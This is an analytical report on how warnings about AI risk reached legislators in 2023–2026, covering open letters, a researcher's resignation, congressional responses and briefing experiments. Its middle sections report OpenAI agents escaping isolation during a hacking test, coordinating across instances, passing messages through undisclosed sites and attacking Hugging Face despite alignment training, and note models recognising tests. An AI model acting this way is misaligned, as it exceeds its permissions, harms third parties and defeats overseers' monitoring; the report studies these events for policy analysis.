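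A scenario can show a minister how one event might lead to another, which a one-sentence statement can't do. But every added step makes the whole story less likely. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance that all ten happen is

0.8^10 ≈ 0.11,

or about 11 per cent. Readers may find the story more convincing because of its details, even though the details lower its probability. Critics can make the opposite mistake and dismiss the danger because one step seems wrong, when other sequences of events could end in the same place.

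JD Vance, the US vice-president, told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read the scenario *AI 2027* and that the subject worried him. He also doubted whether the United States should pause if China did not. Two months later the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which Trippenbach and colleagues cite as an example of policy that favours acceleration over reducing risk. Vance apparently took parts of *AI 2027* seriously, but his fear of losing to China was a reason to favour a different policy from the one it may have been meant to encourage.

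Trippenbach and colleagues doubt that *AI 2027* or the book will mobilise the public. They expect many readers to find *AI 2027* unrealistic, and think the book's title may catch attention but then make people defensive. They inferred both effects from general psychology research, without testing the works' readers. They also work for organisations that campaign or advise on such messages, so they have a professional interest in finding better ones.

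### Online video

Film has changed public debate about other dangers. Trippenbach and colleagues cite *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, and *An Inconvenient Truth*, a 2006 documentary about climate change. They think *The Day After* worked partly because its audience knew about Hiroshima and many people remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. Viewers of a film about an AI takeover will have no such memories, and many will think of *The Terminator*.

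In 2026, AI safety groups were trying to recruit online video creators. They believed that the speed of AI development would make the public more receptive to their predictions, according to an article excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *AI doomsday projections*. Some groups wanted an immediate halt to work on superintelligence, while others wanted viewers to understand that time to act might be running out. Viral warnings could cause trouble for Silicon Valley-backed super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on American elections and were trying to minimise restrictions on the industry.

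Policymakers who see such videos need to know who paid for them. If many creators independently decide to talk about AI risk, that is some evidence of what their audiences care about, but if a campaign group pays them to do it, the number of videos is better evidence of the group's budget. "Signing up" a creator could mean paying a fee or only supplying a briefing, and viewers often can't tell which. Policymakers also need to know when an industry super PAC has paid for videos.

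Some in the industry consider the warnings themselves dangerous. After someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was among those who blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". Even if he was right about the attacker's motive, that would not affect whether the predictions are correct.

### Counter-statements

People who consider the warnings unfounded or misdirected have also published statements. A week after the pause letter, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan replied with an essay called *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, which Struckman and Kupiec cite. As the title indicates, they thought AI posed real dangers but that the signatories had chosen the wrong ones.

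In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen called the idea that AI might decide to kill humanity a category error. He argued that AI is a machine and has no more wish to kill than a toaster does. He was later appointed to the President's science council, but he has wealth and political connections that most essayists lack, so the appointment is not evidence that the essay persuaded anyone.

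Companies use open letters too. Days before *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, nearly every major technology company signed a letter urging the Trump administration to protect open-source AI, according to The AI Daily Brief. The letter concerned open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic did not sign. Amodei responded three days later, warning that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, but he said Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. The companies' letter did not deny catastrophic risk, but it could limit what governments do about that risk, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it.

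Governments have been receptive to both sides. The European legislators accepted the call for attention but rejected some of the alarm, and Sunak reported the sceptics' view while acting on the warning. In September 2026 Trump largely rejected the alarm. The Straits Times reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told members not to panic and said that emergency regulation would lose the race to China. Johnson's argument doesn't depend on the warnings being unfounded, so researchers who dispute them may get the policy they want without having convinced anyone in government.

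Some warnings and counter-statements only appear to contradict each other. The article on video creators reports that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims that AI poses an imminent danger to all of humanity. Someone could share that view and still sign the one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction, because it gives no timeframe.

### What does a signature count show?

Critics of open letters can object that the number of signatures hides the signatories' disagreements and their reasons for signing. The interviews with people who signed the pause letter support this objection. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged the problem nine days after publishing the letter, warning in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that its explanations did not necessarily reflect the signatories' views.

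Organisers can reply that they only wanted to show that concern is widespread. The Center for AI Safety wrote that its one-sentence statement would help create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. The organisers of the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* described a similar purpose. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed the 2026 letter partly for this reason.

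A view is common knowledge when many people hold it, each knows that the others hold it, and each knows that the others know this. Suppose that 300 of a company's 1,000 researchers fear that humans will lose control of AI, but each thinks that only a few colleagues agree, so nobody raises the subject in meetings. If 200 of them sign a public statement, the rest learn that many colleagues share their fear, and everyone knows that everyone else has seen the list. They can now discuss the danger with less fear of seeming eccentric, even if they disagree about its causes. A minister can also raise the danger without seeming to have invented it.

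This reply is convincing for the one-sentence statement, because signatories had only one claim to accept. It is less convincing for the pause letter, whose signatories may have been endorsing any of a dozen claims. Even for a short text, readers can't tell from the number of signatures how common the concern is unless they know how many people could have signed. The first 1,171 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* were 12 per cent of those eligible if 10,000 employees of frontier developers could have signed, but only 3 per cent if 40,000 could have. Those who did not sign may have disagreed with the letter, feared their managers or never heard of it.

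Politicians also use these statements to support more than their organisers claim. When Sunak said that leaders should act because so many developers had warned them, he treated the signatures as evidence that the danger was real. The strength of that evidence depends on what the signatories know. The 2026 signatories may know more than most, because some of them work on unreleased models. However, their employers' endorsement made signing easier, so their signatures are weaker evidence of conviction.

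An anonymous survey of all staff, with separate questions about the danger, its timing and the remedy, would give a minister better information than a list of names. *Pacing the Frontier* partly fills this gap with 76 personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people had to slow a "deadly race" in order to survive. Schulman wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, head of the company Safe Superintelligence, supported the request but warned in a comment quoted by Financial Express that a bad implementation could make things worse.

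## Did a researcher's public resignation in September 2026 move the US Congress?

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic six weeks after more than a thousand employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and he explained his decision on X. Within three days, dozens of members of Congress were calling for urgent action on AI. Several of them cited his post, so it clearly helped to get their attention. But they already had other reasons to worry, and many of their proposals were older than the post. By early December, Congress had not passed a law on the safety of advanced AI models.

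### The post and the week that followed

Coxon had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. In his thread of 8 September, which appears in International Business Times Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers chose their words carefully for the press but admitted their fears in private. According to the translation in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he hoped that incidents such as the Hugging Face attack had made it easier for American developers to agree on a slower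 pace.

Two of Coxon's senior colleagues publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI pursue the goals its makers intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Samuel Marks, who works on how people can supervise very capable models, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction.

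Members of Congress made several proposals on 9 September. The Florida Republican Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session on AI. Ro Khanna, a Democrat from California, called for a federal regulator like those for nuclear energy and aviation, and Senator Chris Van Hollen called for urgent safety talks with China, according to the Hindustan Times. Bernie Sanders invited senators to a private briefing.

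On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He wanted outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination across the industry and international cooperation, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Altman and Musk said within hours that they agreed. Amodei had signed the July letter, so his essay doesn't show that Coxon changed his mind. But it gave Congress a second prominent warning within a week, which makes the effect of the first harder to isolate.

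Congress returned from recess on 14 September. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, demanded a classified briefing for all senators on the testing of frontier models, Chinese access to advanced chips and AI-enabled cyberattacks on American infrastructure, according to The Straits Times. Sanders had arranged his own briefing for 16 September, with an hour for Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra. Stan points out that none of the scheduled speakers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. Tegmark said afterwards that concern about AI was finally breaking through in Washington (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). He had seen the senators' reactions himself, but he also campaigns on the issue, and outsiders can't easily check his impression because the meeting was private.

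### Attention, stated belief and action

The strongest evidence is for the attention the post received. Axios reported that it had over 115 million views by the evening of 9 September. Sanders cited the post in his letter to senators and wrote that Congress needed "SERIOUS discussions" about AI, according to Curi. Ted Cruz said on television that he had read Coxon's whole thread and found it "highly concerning".

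Cruz's remark is also a statement of belief, but he did not learn of the danger from Coxon. In the same appearance, he said he had asked Elon Musk a year earlier how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and that Musk had answered "10-20%". Cruz also shared posts questioning whether Coxon was coordinating with nonprofits that warn about AI and give money to liberal causes, so he apparently distrusted Coxon even though he found the warning alarming.

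Coxon gave other members of Congress a new argument for positions they already held. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called the post "exhibit number 739" for a bill he was already promoting. In April, Sanders had livestreamed a panel from the Capitol on AI as a threat to human existence, with Tegmark and researchers from Canada and China. He complained at the time that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the subject, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026).

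One Democrat who rejected Coxon's warning still supported a select committee, a special panel devoted to AI, so support for the committee was not always a sign of alarm. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes the party's senior member on a congressional committee, who spoke anonymously, as saying of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." The member added that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility, but favoured the select committee because it would save the member's own staff from having to learn about AI in depth.

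Members of Congress acted less often than they made statements. On 9 September the Republican Josh Hawley notified Altman that his Senate subcommittee was investigating the Hugging Face attack, and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal wrote to Altman with questions about it. Both senators asked about the attack, not Coxon's claims. Later that month Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would also pause advanced development until the government set up an agency to protect the public from AI risks, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Introducing a bill is a much smaller step than passing one, because any member can do it.

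Some journalists credited Coxon with greater influence. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) claims that his post brought three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate onto the same legislation, which a decade of hearings had failed to do. Other reports from that week offer little support for this claim. International Business Times Australia describes Cruz and Sanders as working on separate legislation, and by 14 September nobody had published the text of the bipartisan bill under discussion in the Senate.

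### The refusals

House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against emergency regulation and proposed that Congress meet with leading AI executives instead. Some House Democrats asked him to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. The House still recessed so that members could campaign, and it was expected to stay away until after the elections of 3 November, according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026).

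President Trump wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". That week he also called the warnings part of a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", according to The National's *'Clear safety rules' needed amid rapid AI advances, says Bernie Sanders* (2026). He had previously supported at least one safeguard, kill switches that shut down AI systems that behave dangerously.

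The three refused for different reasons. The anonymous Democrat thought Coxon's prediction was wrong, Trump questioned the good faith of the people raising the alarm, and Johnson feared that regulation would give China the lead. Better evidence of danger might have persuaded the Democrat, but not necessarily Johnson.

### Why people believe an insider who gives up equity

Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months. He said employees had to stay for six months before they owned their stock, so he left with none. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain by raising the company's valuation. This answers a common suspicion that people in the industry talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful. He still had equity in OpenAI, but he accused OpenAI as well, and the pause he suggested would probably make that equity less valuable.

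Economists call such a sacrifice a costly signal, because people who mean what they say are more willing to pay the price than people who don't. Suppose a senator begins by thinking that half of those who issue such warnings believe them. Suppose also that 20 per cent of the believers would give up their equity to speak out, but only 2 per cent of the others would. After seeing someone pay that price, the senator should put the chance of sincerity at

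(0.5 × 0.20) / (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.02) ≈ 0.91,

or about 91 per cent.

The chance that the danger is real requires a separate calculation. Suppose the senator is now certain that the researcher is sincere, and thought beforehand that there was a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. The question is how much more often researchers would become alarmed if the danger were real than if it were not. If they would do so twice as often, the new estimate is

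(0.1 × 2) / (0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.18,

or about 18 per cent. The equity does not appear in this calculation at all. Giving up ten times as much money would make the researcher's sincerity more certain, but would not make him a better forecaster.

The number of people who could have resigned also matters. If 10,000 people work for frontier developers and one in 2,000 is alarmed enough to resign publicly, about five will do so, and the public will hear from them even if all their colleagues disagree. A single resignation is therefore weak evidence of what informed people think, unless colleagues confirm that they share the concern.

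Coxon's most quoted claim was about what AI developers believe, which a former employee is well placed to report. Hubinger and Marks supported that claim, but they did not endorse all his forecasts. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, but thought current models posed relatively little risk. Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, and later told the New York City Council that loss of control was more likely than not on the present path. A policymaker who heard only that Anthropic staff agreed with Coxon would have missed this difference.

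Coxon also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he expected competition to force companies to cut corners later. He based this forecast on general knowledge of the industry and disclosed no test results that other experts could examine. Marks wrote that concern tends to rise with seniority inside AI companies. This could mean that people worry more as they learn more, or that the people who joined early were already the most worried.

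Besides money, a researcher who resigns in public may want fame or to help a cause he cares about. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. If campaigners had helped him, policymakers would have reason to treat him and them as one source rather than two, but the help would not make his prediction less likely to come true.

### What had alarmed Congress already

Two months before Coxon's post, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. According to METR's August 2026 report, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents had probably done it, according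 to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

Politicians could react to this without accepting any forecast about extinction, because there was an identifiable victim and a company to question, and the agents had done something that would be a crime if a person did it. The story was still developing when Coxon resigned. That week, Stan reports, six research groups said the agents had used at least ten other undisclosed sites to pass messages. The previous week, OpenAI had told journalists that its newest model amounted to artificial general intelligence, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*.

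Some members cited several of these events together. Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, said that safety researchers were resigning and that powerful models were "breaking out of their labs". In his letter to senators, Sanders mentioned both Coxon's post and the "recent incident" at Hugging Face.

Many of the proposals also predated the post. The table tracks five proposals and draws on Crowell & Moring, Curi, the Hindustan Times, Solender and Lau, and Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

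| Proposal | Before Coxon's post | After it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (incident reports, audits, emergency powers over developers) | The Republican Jay Obernolte introduced it in June | Trahan was rewriting it in November |
| Kill switch for AI systems | Lieu already had a bipartisan bill | Lieu planned to push for it in the new Congress |
| Pause on advanced AI and ban on superintelligence | Sanders was already promoting legislation for a pause | Sanders and Casar introduced a bill for both later in September |
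| House select committee on AI | Lieu and Bill Foster apparently raised it with Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, a week earlier | Jeffries had still not ruled it out in October |
| Special session on AI | No known proposal | Luna suggested it on 9 September, but the House went into recess |

The approaching election gave members another reason to speak. Republicans controlled both chambers, so Democrats could blame them for inaction. Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, told Solender that Republicans "should be ashamed" of having done nothing, and many of his colleagues said they would tackle AI in 2027 if they won. Members may have made these promises because they were alarmed, because they were campaigning, or both.

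### What evidence would separate the causes?

Dated drafts and emails from congressional offices would help most. If Hawley's staff began writing to Altman in August, the post did not cause the investigation, though it may have affected when he announced it. If they began on the evening of 8 September, the post is a much more plausible cause.

Researchers could also count the members who first spoke about AI risk after the post. The January 2026 survey of members' public statements found nothing substantial on AI from 151 of them. If many of the 151 first spoke between 8 and 11 September, and few had done so after the attack became public in July or METR reported on it in August, that would suggest the post had an effect of its own. The comparison would have to allow for the summer recess, when members are away from Washington and have fewer occasions to speak.

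Only about a third of senators face voters in any one election, so comparing them with the rest can test whether the November election explains the reaction. If it does, senators with seats at stake should have responded more than those with years left to serve. The gap should be smaller if the post or the attack explains the reaction.

Another useful comparison is the safety researcher who left Anthropic earlier in 2026 to pursue poetry and warned that the world was in danger. If Congress responded strongly to him, the attack would seem less necessary to explain what Congress did in September. A weak response would suggest that resignations matter more after a visible incident, although the two men also wrote different things and reached different numbers of people.

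The content of the proposals gives some clues about what prompted them. Schumer asked about cyberattacks and chips, which fit the attack and the rivalry with China better than Coxon's forecast. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy proposed letting people sue when AI agents hack them. The Sanders–Casar bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to enter secured systems without authorisation, which is close to what happened at Hugging Face. Other proposals reflect Coxon's main fear. Khanna planned a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until the government had safeguards, and Trahan wanted developers to disclose such work and submit it to audits. But the same warning had already appeared in the July letter and in the work of many earlier writers.

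On this evidence, the post probably affected when members spoke and what they cited more than the policies they wanted. The clearest case is the select committee, which would have looked like a direct response to Coxon if not for the discussion a week earlier.

### The autumn hearings and the White House accord

Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing on rogue AI agents on 30 September. One witness was Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI partly because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly. In his spoken evidence, which he later published in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he estimated a chance of about 50 per cent that AI companies would automate their own research by the end of 2028. He said they would then run groups of agents hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face, and people would depend on the agents' own explanations of their actions.

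The attack supports part of this argument. Kokotajlo said the agents knew they were exceeding their task and went ahead, although they had apparently received alignment training and scored reasonably well on alignment tests. This is good evidence that such tests can miss dangerous behaviour, but weaker evidence about what much more capable systems would do or when companies will build them. He expected warning signs to become harder to spot because models are getting better at hacking and at recognising when they are being tested, and they reveal less of their reasoning.

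Kokotajlo asked for two policies. One was more transparency, because METR had investigated only one of several incidents and had six days on OpenAI's premises. The other was to cut the share of computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic use to automate AI research from about half to perhaps 10 per cent. He told the senators that Amodei, Altman and Musk had agreed on the need to slow down but had not yet done so in a meaningful way.

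On 5 October he repeated his call for transparency and a slower pace at the New York City Council, alongside Coxon and Alex Turner. Google's representative, Alice Friend, supported a comprehensive federal framework, while the council's Speaker, Julie Menin, criticised the industry's reliance on voluntary safeguards, according to RTTNews (2026). The council had gone further than Congress in making companies answer for themselves in public, but it could not write the federal rules Friend wanted.

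Trump had agreed to more voluntary safeguards a few days earlier. On 29 September he signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

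The accord came two weeks after Trump called the warnings a hoax, so his signature is poor evidence that he had come to believe them. He may have wanted to reassure voters, and the companies may have hoped to avoid stricter rules. The outside auditor resembles the evaluators in Amodei's essay, but that alone doesn't show that the essay influenced the text.

### From the election to early December

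Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and were due to take control on 3 January 2027. Until then, Republicans decided what came to a vote. According to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), House Republicans hoped to pass an AI bill from the summer that Obernolte co-wrote before they lost their majority. The bill would give a centre for AI standards and testing 100 million dollars a year. Trahan was considering going ahead with her version of the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte.

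The votes Congress did hold were on other subjects. The House passed a Ratepayer Protection Act in September, which seems to be the data-centre bill that Johnson promised to bring to the floor. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that also deals with the cost of supplying data centres with electricity. Legislators of both parties could support these bills without taking a position on loss of control.

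A scandal over Nvidia's chip sales to China also competed for attention. In late November, members of both parties were trying to add chip export controls to the annual defence bill. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists the inquiries that members have promised for 2027. Its newest entries on 1 December were about Google's dealings with schools, Nvidia's chips and government surveillance. But Lau and colleagues also expect Democrats to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

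More than two dozen members of the House joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group that plans to help write bills and to investigate quickly when AI systems malfunction. One of its three leaders, the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, had responded to Coxon's post by calling for "prudent policymaking" and saying "we need AI to flourish".

The proposal for a select committee on AI met resistance over existing committees' powers, which had little to do with whether Coxon was right. Senator John Hickenlooper urged both candidates for Senate Democratic leader to create one, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Van Hollen, who was challenging Schumer for the post, supported a joint committee of both chambers. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* argued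 for one as a response to automated AI research, the danger that had led Coxon to resign. But Sanders, who was in line to chair a committee, did not immediately endorse Hickenlooper's idea, and Cruz said that taking AI away from his own committee made "no sense". In the House, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a select committee to protect their powers.

On 1 December, Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer, who had not said whether he wanted a new committee. That afternoon a House subcommittee, still under Republican control, held a hearing on how AI is "improving American lives and advancing discovery" (House Science Committee, *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing*, 2026).

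## How do briefings and personal networks carry claims into government?

Coxon published his warning, but most people who take a claim directly to a policymaker do so in an email, meeting or conversation that no reporter covers. Bernie Sanders's private briefing for senators in September 2026 was unusual because it made the news. Since outsiders can rarely observe these exchanges, some of the best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers randomly chose which politicians received a message.

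### Emails to state legislators

In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff ran an experiment in which they and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 American state legislative offices. They describe it in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023).

Each legislator's office received one of six emails at random. Two told a story, two offered expert information with a fact sheet, and two control emails only gave background on the think tank. Within each pair, one email framed AI as a matter of economic and technological competition and the other as a matter of ethics. The competition story included the growing rivalry between the United States and China, and the ethics story included the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition. The emails also invited legislators to a webinar. An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked on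 a link to learn more, registered for the webinar or attended it.

Expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent relative to the control emails, and stories raised it by 34 per cent. Schiff and Schiff conclude that stories worked as well as expert information, but not better. Offices were equally interested in ethics and competition.

Clicks show interest but not agreement, so they don't establish that the stories were "persuasive", as Schiff and Schiff call them in an article for general readers. An assistant might open a story about a wrongful arrest and conclude that the police were at fault, not the software. The experiment didn't measure votes, bills or beliefs. The control emails also linked to an organisation's website, which is less inviting than a story, so the difference in links may explain part of the effect.

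Offices in well-resourced legislatures engaged more with the emails, and so did offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI. Schiff and Schiff see a dilemma, because the legislatures with the least access to information probably need it most. An organisation that judges its emails by the response will end up writing to the offices that already have the most help.

The experiment took place a year before ChatGPT was released, and its emails were about competition and ethics, not catastrophe. It shows that a little-known organisation can interest some legislators in AI by email, but it doesn't show that a story about loss of control would work as well.

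### Does a briefing change what legislators support?

Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information*, measured whether legislators put their names to bills, an outcome closer to a decision. In 2015 he worked as an unpaid intern for a cross-party group concerned with veterans in a southern state legislature. His access began when he asked a personal contact for a meeting with the Speaker's chief of staff. He prepared one-page reports on 16 bills, chose four at random for each of 76 legislators, and discussed those four with each legislator for about 15 minutes.

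Legislators cosponsored 8.1 per cent of the bills he had not explained to them and 13.5 per cent of those he had. That is an increase of over 60 per cent in relative terms, but only 5.4 percentage points. He therefore had to explain a bill about

1 / 0.054 ≈ 19

times to gain one extra signature.

One of the 16 bills contained a serious drafting error, and he described it critically. Legislators who heard about the error were 17 percentage points less likely to vote for the bill. This result rests on a single bill, but it suggests legislators responded to what he told them and not just to a friendly visit. The briefings mostly moved legislators who were inclined to support a bill, and did not win over those inclined to oppose it. If briefings on AI risk work the same way, they could widen disagreement in a legislature while making each side better informed.

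Legislators in this state shared offices, and in 2016 Zelizer repeated the experiment to see whether briefing one legislator also affected their officemate. In the Niskanen Center podcast *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), he puts the effect on officemates at about 60 per cent of the effect on the legislators who were briefed. On his round figures, 100 briefings would gain about five signatures directly and three more through officemates. Across the two experiments, he found that legislators took such cues from each other mostly in the later stages of a bill.

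Christian Fong found a similar pattern in the US Congress. When a member joined a committee mid-session, colleagues who usually cosponsored that member's bills voted with the member about four more times per session on the committee's subjects. A campaigner who convinces one trusted committee member may therefore reach several others without meeting them. A weak argument could spread the same way, because the colleagues rely on the member and don't examine it themselves.

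It also seems to matter who gives the briefing. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments in which lobbyists gave legislators research on bills. None found that the lobbyists increased support. In the first, a legislative staffer and a citizen advocate who was a disabled veteran gave the same information to different legislators. Legislators cosponsored 26.7 per cent of the bills assigned to the staffer, 13.5 per cent of those assigned to the advocate and 16.3 per cent of those assigned to neither. Part of the staffer's advantage came from chance differences in the bills he was assigned. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated that his briefings raised support by about four percentage points.

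Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators are cautious about information from lobbyists, but the evidence is only suggestive. The advocate's figure comes from just 96 pairings of a legislator with a bill, so chance alone could shift it by about seven points in either direction, which is more than the staffer's whole effect. The experiment also used only one staffer and one advocate, so it can't show whether any difference between them came from their jobs or from the individuals. In the other three experiments, lobbyists for colleges asked legislators to tweet in support of education funding. Never more than 3.4 per cent did, so a modest effect would have been hard to detect.

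AI policy in American states was once similar in some ways to bills that help veterans, which are popular, get little attention and face few organised opponents. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, combines a survey of state legislators with case studies of AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Between 2019 and 2022, legislators of both parties often deferred to nonpartisan experts, partly because neither party had settled positions on AI. Cooperation became harder as lobbying grew more coordinated and AI became tied to issues on which the parties already disagreed. Only 129 of the 7,355 invited legislators took the survey, so the case studies are the better evidence. If the researchers are right, an expert's briefing could influence legislators more in 2020 than it can now.

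### ControlAI's meetings with British lawmakers

ControlAI's campaign on superintelligence centres on private briefings. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by one of its policy advisers, leticiagarcia (2025), describes meetings with more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

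The adviser first looked for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI, but found this slow. Cold emails worked better than expected, as long as someone followed up persistently. Each meeting ended with a request for an introduction to a colleague. A typical briefing lasted 45 minutes.

About 80 to 85 per cent of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, and most of that group knew it mainly from occasional use of programs such as ChatGPT. Some assumed that if an AI system behaved badly, an engineer must have programmed it to. MPs usually have three to five staff, many of whom deal mainly with constituents' problems, so few offices had anyone with time to study AI. Several MPs and staffers said technology companies often lobbied them about AI's benefits, and that they were glad to hear from someone about the risks.

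In ControlAI's private briefings, the adviser rarely opened by arguing that AI could cause extinction, because a campaigner has little authority on the question. Quoting the one-sentence public statement of 2023 and pointing out who had signed it worked better, because it made the conversation more credible.

One in three of the lawmakers then publicly supported ControlAI's campaign, which acknowledged the concern about extinction and called for regulation of the most powerful systems. By February 2026 the adviser had given more than 140 briefings, and over 100 parliamentarians had backed the campaign. Dividing one number by the other would not give a new success rate, because some supporters may have joined without a briefing and some briefings were for staff.

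Lawmakers' public support for the campaign is a better measure of a briefing's effect than their compliments after a meeting, since British politicians are usually polite to visitors. But ControlAI reports no comparison group. Lawmakers who accept a meeting about AI risk may already be worried about it, and some might have signed after reading a single email. To find out what the briefings add, ControlAI could randomly split the lawmakers who agree to meet into two halves, brief one this month and the other next month, and invite both to support the campaign between the two rounds of briefings.

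Staff and MPs had warned ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". Such advice had been common. Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, report interviews from 2019 and 2020 with 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy in governments, international bodies, companies and civil society. One thought that talk of global catastrophe scared senior leaders and preferred the phrase "tail end risk mitigation". Another, who wanted to discuss such risks with generals, hoped they would one day stop taking him for "a doomsday prepper". ControlAI's statement has since gained a hundred signatures, so at least some politicians no longer fear the word, although ChatGPT and the warnings of 2023 probably did more to change this than any campaigner's choice of language.

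Some briefings inform policymakers without asking them to support a campaign. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a 2026 booklet from the Federation of American Scientists, presents the views that AI is mostly hype, that it could lead to superintelligence, and that it is a powerful but normal technology which institutions will absorb over decades. It suggests questions to ask anyone who proposes a policy, including what evidence would change their mind and whether that evidence will arrive in time to act on it. An MP could put these questions to both ControlAI and a technology company's lobbyist. They would be harder to answer than a request to explain the risk, because each visitor would have to say what would count against their own position.

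### How Britain turned to AI safety in 2023

The British government changed its approach to AI risk within a few months in 2023. Critics attributed this to a well-funded network of people who feared that AI could destroy humanity, and the government disputed that account.

| 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | A government white paper describes existential risks from AI as "high impact, low probability" |
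| April | The investor Ian Hogarth publishes a warning about "God-like AI" in the Financial Times; the government announces a £100 million AI taskforce |
| May | Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; six days later they sign the one-sentence statement on extinction |
| June | The government announces an AI Safety Summit and appoints Hogarth to chair the taskforce |
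| September | The taskforce takes the name Frontier AI Taskforce, and the government says the summit will focus on frontier AI |
| November | Governments including China's attend the summit at Bletchley Park |

Hogarth, who had invested in Anthropic and other AI companies, argued in an essay that a race to build extremely powerful AI could make humanity obsolete or destroy it, and that governments and developers should slow down. The essay went viral, and he was soon running a government taskforce. Ministers had first intended it to build up Britain's own AI capability, but it put much more emphasis on safety after he arrived.

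The taskforce's priorities changed when its leadership did, which is some of the best evidence that a particular person mattered. It is not conclusive, though. Sunak's government chose Hogarth after he had published his views, so his appointment may have resulted from an earlier change of mind in Downing Street.

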